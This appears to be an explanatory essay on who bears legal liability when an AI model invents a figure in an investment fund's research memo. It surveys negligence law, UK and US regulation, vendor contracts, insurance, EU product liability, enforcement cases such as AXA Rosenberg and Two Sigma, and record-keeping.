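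To win a negligence claim, a client has to prove that the firm owed a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists conduct that the taskforce thinks likely to breach the duty, including using a new tool without proper investigation and failing to oversee its output. Not telling the client about the use of AI may also be a breach. The standard is what a reasonable body of the profession would do, so a firm gains some protection if its rivals check AI output no more carefully. However, English judges can reject a common practice that has no logical basis.

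A professional could also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce's main example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available system would have detected. The same argument could apply to the invented backlog. A program that checks every figure against the source documents would probably have found no support for the $900 million, and a firm that had such a program but didn't run it would have to explain why.

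An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness, including careless use of AI, but not for the AI's own mistakes. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this kind of liability requires a wrong by another person, and an AI is not a person in law. The claimant therefore has to show that a person was careless or that the firm was badly run. If the firm did everything a competent firm would do and the model still invented a figure, nobody was negligent, and the client bears the loss. The taskforce acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable as systems become more autonomous.

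### The reviewer and the senior manager

Clients have little reason to sue the analyst, because the employer is liable for the analyst's carelessness and has more money. The analyst is more likely to lose a bonus or a job than to be sued. A regulator could act against the analyst personally, but a case against someone who approved ten memos a day on the firm's orders would look weak unless the analyst had lied about checking them.

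UK law puts more pressure on executives. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms, including fund managers, since December 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. The FCA can fine or ban a manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. The FCA has to prove each of these points, and it says in its guidance that it will not judge managers with hindsight. Any fine goes to the state, so the regime does not directly repay the pension fund.

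In the case most relevant to bought-in models, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by an outside supplier in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. It found that he had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A head of research who accepted a vendor's accuracy figures without testing the tool on the fund's own memos could face the same criticism.

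For that executive, reasonable steps would probably include testing the reviewers as well as the model, and setting a workload that makes review possible. If reviewers do badly on a planted-error test and the executive then halves the number of memos per person, the change is evidence of a reasonable step, whereas if nothing changes, the test is evidence that the executive knew the reviewers were missing errors.

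The United States has no equivalent statement of responsibilities for fund executives. The SEC can discipline a supervisor who fails reasonably to supervise someone who breaks the securities laws. The supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and the supervisor had no reason to doubt that people were following them. If an honest mistake in an internal memo breaks no securities law, the SEC can't discipline the supervisor on this ground.

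### What a broker's analyst certifies

If the fund's model copied the $900 million figure from a broker's report, the broker's analyst had signed a certification for that report. Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC) has required this since 2003, following a scandal in which Wall Street analysts recommended shares they privately disparaged. The analyst must state in each research report that its views accurately reflect their personal views about the company and its securities, and must also say whether any of their pay was tied to those views.

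An analyst can honestly sign this certificate for a draft that a model wrote, just as for a junior colleague's, provided the analyst has weighed the evidence and agrees. If the analyst let the model choose the rating and has no opinion of the company, the certificate is false, even if the report's prediction proves right. Automation bias makes this distinction hard to apply. Shaw and Nave's participants confidently adopted a model's wrong answers. An analyst who does the same holds the view being certified, so the certificate is true, and the rule does nothing to improve the research.

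The certificate also covers only the analyst's views, so an analyst who believes a false backlog figure can sign it honestly. A client seeking compensation would need another claim, and federal securities fraud requires proof that the broker knew the figure was false or acted recklessly. The broker will reply that it made an honest mistake and that its small print told clients not to rely on the report alone.

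That reply may get weaker as more people learn that language models invent figures. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper about lawyers, argues that false output is a foreseeable engineering risk, so professionals who use these tools owe more diligence than they would if the errors were unpredictable. By the same reasoning, a broker that published unchecked figures could hardly claim to be surprised that one was invented. The outcome of the case would probably depend on whether publishing them was reckless or only careless.

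Fraud also requires a human state of mind, which is hard to establish when software produced the statement. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore case about an automated trading platform, the judge looked at what the programmer knew when writing the relevant code, because the program was largely deterministic. That approach is of little use with a language model, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced the $900 million figure. The UK taskforce's view is that people must have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's objectives or deploying it, but need not have reviewed the particular statement.

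Some brokers may offer research through a chatbot. The taskforce thinks courts would treat a chatbot's statements as the firm's own if the firm presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. If the firm says clearly that nobody reviews the answers, it is less likely to be responsible for each one, though it may still have implied something about how it tested the tool. American brokers can't say that nobody reviews their research reports for retail investors, because a qualified person must approve those reports.

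### Why the vendor rarely pays

The false figure came from the model, but the model's vendor is the hardest party to hold liable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that a contract between provider and user will often decide who bears the loss. The American Banker opinion article on model risk says that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Luo and colleagues paid about $1.50 per memo when they used GPT-5.5. At that price, a fund that produced 10,000 memos a year would pay about $15,000, so under such a cap it could recover at most that much of a $6.25 million loss from the vendor.

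Vendors' standard terms usually make the customer responsible for checking output before relying on it. A vendor's promise to cover legal claims typically applies to copyright claims, not to claims over inaccurate output. Large banks can negotiate better terms, but no vendor that charges a dollar or two per memo could afford to cover losses on the trades that follow.

Many funds buy a research tool from a smaller company that builds on someone else's model. A&O Shearman calls this company's position the "squeezed middle". Its customers may insist that it accept some liability, while the model's developer accepts almost none, so it has to carry the remaining risk or pass it back. A fund should ask whether such a supplier has the money to cover the liability it accepts.

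The pension fund has no contract with the vendor, so it would have to prove that the vendor owed it a duty of care. The UK taskforce considers such a duty unlikely for the developer of a general-purpose model, which people can use in many ways that the developer can't foresee. A duty is more plausible for the developer of a specialised application who knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for professionals to detect. A tool sold to funds for writing research memos comes fairly close to that description. In the United States, courts in most states would probably reject the claim at an earlier stage, because they generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract or special relationship.

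### Insurance and the EU's product liability rules

Insurance fills part of the gap. An investment firm normally buys professional liability insurance, which covers claims of careless advice, and directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives. These policies pay for claims against the firm or its executives, not for falls in the portfolio's value, so a loss that was nobody's fault is not covered. They also exclude proven fraud, and often problems the firm knew about when it bought the policy.

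Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from commercial general liability policies, according to American Banker. For a fund, an AI exclusion in its professional policy would be far more serious, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damaged property and claims such as libel, and would rarely have covered a bad investment. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that would remove nearly any claim connected with AI from professional and executive cover. A firm that uses models for research should look for such wording at each renewal and answer the insurer's questions about human review as carefully as it would answer a regulator's.

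In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Our pension fund's claim would still fail for several reasons. Only natural persons can claim compensation. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, except for property and data used for professional purposes. Its preamble says that purely economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, and a fall in a share's price is an economic loss, not damage to property. The preamble also says that information is not a product, so a vendor could argue that its software worked and only the content of the memo was wrong.

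National law can still provide other routes to compensation. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove negligence in AI cases, but dropped it in 2025. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to A&O Shearman. The Law Commission is reviewing how that law treats software, but a change would help a fund's investors only if it also included financial loss.

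### AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma

The most expensive cases about investment models began with ordinary software problems and became enforcement cases because of what the firms did afterwards. A coding error in AXA Rosenberg's quantitative investment model disabled one of its main risk controls. According to the SEC (2011), the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, learned of the error in June 2009, told others to keep quiet about it and delayed the repair. In October he denied to the board that the model had any significant errors. Meanwhile, the firm blamed other causes when clients asked about poor performance. It informed the SEC in late March 2010, after learning that examiners were coming, and told clients in April.

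AXA Rosenberg and its affiliates repaid clients' entire loss of $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. *AXA Rosenberg Group LLC*, an entry in NYU's database of SEC cases, lists charges against them under two provisions that require proof only of negligence. Rosenberg himself paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings.

By contrast, the SEC took no action against a less senior executive, whose cooperation it credited. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* describes this executive as having had a limited role in the concealment and having argued that the chief executive should know about the error. For an analyst who finds that a model has been inventing figures, a written warning to a superior is probably the best personal protection.

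The SEC found that staff at Two Sigma, a quantitative investment manager, had recognised weaknesses in some of its models by March 2019, but that the firm did not fix them until August 2023. Employees could change the settings of live models without anyone's approval. One employee did so, and some client accounts earned less than they should have. In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, having already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025) reports that the SEC sued the employee, Jian Wu, in September 2025, alleging that he had secretly manipulated at least 14 models to increase his pay.

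Both cases are relevant to models that write investment memos, because these models have known, inherent weaknesses. A fund that has measured how often its memos contain false claims but done nothing about it is in a similar position to Two Sigma. A fund that has never checked is not much safer, because published figures on memo errors make it harder to claim ignorance.

### False claims about AI, and a supercomputer called K1

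Regulators can act against a firm that exaggerates what its AI does, even if no client has lost money. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had falsely said that it used clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, to improve its AI's investment predictions. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC also found that Global Predictions' contract contained an improper clause limiting its liability. Troutman Pepper Locke traces these settlements to failures in the firms' compliance programs.

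Outright frauds lead to larger sums. *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal* (Ruscoe, 2025) describes a man who pleaded guilty to deceiving investors with claims about AI trading. But the small cases matter more to an honest fund. If the pension fund's manager had promised that analysts verify every figure in every memo, the SEC could use the approval log to show that this was false. It wouldn't have to prove that the $900 million caused anyone a loss, so this may be the easiest case to bring against the firm.

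The one well-known private lawsuit over an AI-run mandate ended without a ruling on responsibility. In 2017 Tyndaris, a Monaco investment manager, agreed to run an account for MMWWVWM, the company of a Hong Kong investor named Li, with all decisions following signals from K1, a supercomputer that analysed news and social media. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which draws on the parties' court filings, the client wanted no human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. Trading began in December 2017, and the notional amount reached $2.5 billion. The account lost about $22 million, $20 million of it on 14 February 2018, and the client stopped the trading.

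Tyndaris sued for $3 million in unpaid fees. The client counterclaimed for its losses, saying that Tyndaris misrepresented what K1 could do. The issues for trial included how Tyndaris tested the system, whether it acted as a prudent manager, and how much human intervention was appropriate. Financial Advisor's *Who to take to court when a robot loses your fortune* also reports a disagreement over K1's purpose. Its developer, Daniel Mattes, said that it wasn't designed to set stop losses, the price limits at which a position closes automatically. Tyndaris's lawyers denied overselling the system and said that it never guaranteed a profit.

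The case settled, according to Crowe's *AI and Disputes*, so no judge ruled on these questions. Simmons & Simmons expected some defendants to argue that an AI's independent decision breaks the chain of causation, but thought the argument unlikely to persuade a court. Our pension fund has a simpler complaint than Li's company, which asked for a system without human judgment and got one. The fund was paying for a person's judgment, so it can ask what that person did.

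None of these cases involves research written by a language model. Few AI liability cases of any kind had reached the courts by July 2026, as 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) observes. Similar mistakes in other professions suggest what to expect. Courts in several countries have dealt with lawyers who filed documents citing cases an AI had made up. Many of the lawyers said they hadn't known it could do this, but that didn't excuse them, because they had signed the documents. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its A$440,000 fee for an Australian government report that contained invented references. Funds may well settle their own cases quietly too, by waiving fees, in which case few will reach a court.

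### Records that show who decided what

Anyone who wants to prove or disprove a claim about the pump memo will need records from the day of the decision. The table lists the records the fund should have kept.

| Record | In the pump case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and prompt | An instruction to write "not disclosed" when a figure is missing | Whether the firm used the tool sensibly, and whether the vendor had changed it |
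| Source documents and when they arrived | A filing and press release that mention no backlog | Whether the model invented the figure or copied it |
| First draft and approved memo | $900 million in both | Whether the reviewer changed anything |
| Reviewer's corrections, reasons and list of claims traced | Margin corrected from 14% to 11%; backlog not traced | What the reviewer checked |
| Number of memos the reviewer handled that day | Ten | Whether a proper check was possible |
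| Portfolio manager's reason for the order | "Backlog covers next year's sales" | Whether the figure caused the purchase |
| Order and broker's confirmation | $40 million of shares | The size of the loss |

The manager's written reason for buying the shares is the evidence most likely to decide the pension fund's claim. If the manager had written that the shares looked cheap, the firm could argue that the backlog made no difference to the decision.

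The model's explanation belongs in the file, though Ren and colleagues rank it as the weakest kind of evidence. They suggest that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a decision from five things: timestamped inputs, the stated reasoning, the model's version and settings, the link between the order and its purpose, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed records all five.

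Running the model again can help show whether the backlog affected its recommendation, and the UK taskforce accepts simulations with different inputs as possible evidence. Ren and colleagues cite tests on financial tasks in which leading models gave the same result on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time, so an expert could run the model 20 times with the backlog figure and 20 times without it. If the model recommended buying in 19 runs with the figure and six without, the figure clearly affected the model's recommendation, but the pension fund would still have to show that it affected the manager's decision.

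American advisers generally have to keep required records for five years. The SEC's books-and-records rule, 204-2, has no special provision for AI, and Troutman Pepper Locke advises keeping more, such as prompts and earlier drafts, where the risk is higher. Five years may be too short for a firm with British clients, because an English claim for breach of contract can start up to six years after the breach. Brokers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate changed or deleted records. A fund would do well to do the same, because few judges will trust a log that the firm could have edited after the loss.

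Some firms will worry, correctly, that detailed logs give the other side evidence to use against them. A log showing that the analyst approved the memo in four minutes would be very damaging. But missing records can also hurt a firm. According to A&O Shearman, English courts can draw inferences against a defendant, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant created uncertainty by failing to keep records.

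### Does a named reviewer only take the blame?

Requiring a named person to approve each memo is meant to make clear who is accountable. The American Banker article asks whether a bank could tell its regulator who is accountable for each AI agent: "not the committee, not the function, the human". Critics answer that such a person may be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they have little control over the automated system but get most of the blame when it fails.

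Something similar happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, according to Financial Advisor, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some blame. But Uber, not the driver, had decided to cut the number of people in each car from two to one and to switch off automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving.

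A reviewer with ten memos a day is in a similar position, with less than half the time needed to check each one fully. Nobody can inspect the model to see why it produced $900 million. If the firm can discipline the analyst for failing to catch the figure, it has less reason to reduce the workload or pay for software that looks figures up.

Still, no longer naming a responsible person would probably make things worse. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that used a simulated cockpit, people who knew they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than other participants. Checking the aid was quick, though, so the result supports naming someone only where that person can check the model's work. Committee approval also makes it easier for each member to leave the checking to the others.

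The objection is therefore mainly about what the signature means. An analyst who signs "reviewed" takes responsibility for all 54 claims after checking perhaps 14. The firm could instead have the analyst sign only for the work actually done, with a list of the 14 claims traced to the filing and a statement that the analyst read the notes. The executive who set the workload would sign for the other 40. Whoever signed for the claim about the invented backlog would then have to account for it. The executive is also the person who can assign fewer memos or buy better software.
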